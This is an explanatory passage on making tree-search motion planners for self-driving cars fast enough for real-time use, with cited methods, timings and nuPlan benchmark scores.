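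A planner can also share the most computationally demanding part of the network between branches. In *Motion Planning in Compressed Representation Spaces* (2026), a network encodes the scene once, and 24 calls to a smaller decoder reuse the result during the search. The search chooses among short codes that stand for manoeuvres and keeps only the two best partial plans at each of three steps. This small search worked better than the larger ones in the comparison. *ReVAD* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) similarly runs Monte Carlo tree search on a compact encoding of the scene, which takes less computation than predicting future camera images.

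Making the car's other networks smaller leaves more time for the search. In ResWorld, a camera-based planner, 48.5 million of the 80.8 million parameters are used to estimate depth and build a bird's-eye map that covers every patch of ground around the car. *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026) replaces such a map with a much smaller representation, which reduced computing time and kept planning accuracy competitive.

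### Making the simulation itself faster

If iterations are cheap enough, a search may not need guidance to meet its deadline. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Vec-QMDP*, rebuilt the belief search of Hi-Drive so that an ordinary processor can work on many futures at once:

1. Draw 64 scenarios from the belief, each of which fixes where every other road user will go.
2. Try each first action in all 64. From then on, treat each scenario as certain, so that the 64 search trees no longer depend on one another.
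3. Give eight trees to each of eight processor threads. Each thread advances its eight trees together, using instructions that operate on eight numbers at a time.
4. Average the results over the scenarios to choose the first action.

The search takes 14 milliseconds, compared with 503 for Hi-Drive, and giving the search more time did not improve the driving. The total is 65 milliseconds including the network that predicts the other road users' behavior. These times were measured on a server processor. Earlier tests of similar software suggest that a chip for cars would be about 2.2 times slower, so the search would take around 31 milliseconds. On a single thread, as on Motional's cars, the search would probably take more than 100 milliseconds.

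The speed depends on simplifications. Because the planner assumes that all uncertainty disappears after the first action, it undervalues moves that would reveal another driver's intentions. Its nine options are also long and standardised, each following one of three paths for two seconds, with or without a one-metre shift to the side.

The planner's search trees use hand-written rules, not a learned policy, to drive the simulated car. These rules run well in parallel because every tree carries out nearly the same steps. On the hard nuPlan set, the planner scored 82.8 with non-reactive traffic and 84.2 with reactive traffic. DriveRL, Xiaomi's policy, scored 90.0 and 89.2 on the same set without search. Fast search has therefore not made up for weaker driving rules. Jin and colleagues have so far tested the planner only in simulation.

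### More time for the decisions that need it

The limit of 100 milliseconds applies to the trajectory the car is currently following. A choice of manoeuvre can often wait longer, so some planners run the search less often. *An Extended Horizon Tactical Decision-Making for Automated Driving* (Essalmi, Garrido and Nashashibi, 2025) uses tree search only to choose among six manoeuvres, such as changing lanes or braking. The search stops after one second or 50 situations. Pruning, which cuts off unpromising branches, reduced the median time from 196 to 114 milliseconds. Without pruning, the search occasionally took far longer, which is a bigger problem than a slow median because the car needs an answer every time.

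Both test roads can trap a planner with a short horizon. On each, a slow vehicle blocks the right lane. On the first road, the left lane ends ahead, and on the second, the car has to take an exit on the right. A planner that looked five seconds ahead overtook the slow vehicle, then got stuck in the left lane on the first road and missed the exit on the second. The tree search stayed behind the slow vehicle and avoided both problems. The search has no learned component and has yet to be tested on a real vehicle.

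A slow component can run in the background without delaying a fast one. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner* (2026), a quick on-board planner keeps proposing short trajectories while a large model that interprets camera images chooses among them. The situation has changed by the time the choice arrives, so the system follows or favours the current trajectory closest to the one the model picked. If no valid answer arrives, the fast planner continues alone and stops conservatively. A long tree search could run in the background in the same way.

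A car could also save computation by searching only when the policy seems inadequate on its own. In Wang and colleagues' parking clips, learned guidance saved the most search time in hard cases and little in easy ones, although it slowed the search where the policy's path was a poor fit. Skipping the search in easy cases reduces average computation, but the on-board computer must still be fast enough for the hardest case at full speed.

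Dead ends are often an exception, because a car that is shuffling in front of a parking bay or waiting behind a parked van is moving slowly or not at all. It has time to search for a second or more, provided that it keeps watching for approaching traffic, so even the version of Motional's search that took 912 milliseconds would be fast enough. A lack of progress for several seconds is also a simple signal to start searching. This signal comes too late for a dead end that the car approaches at speed, such as a missed exit, where the search has to finish while there is still time to change lanes.
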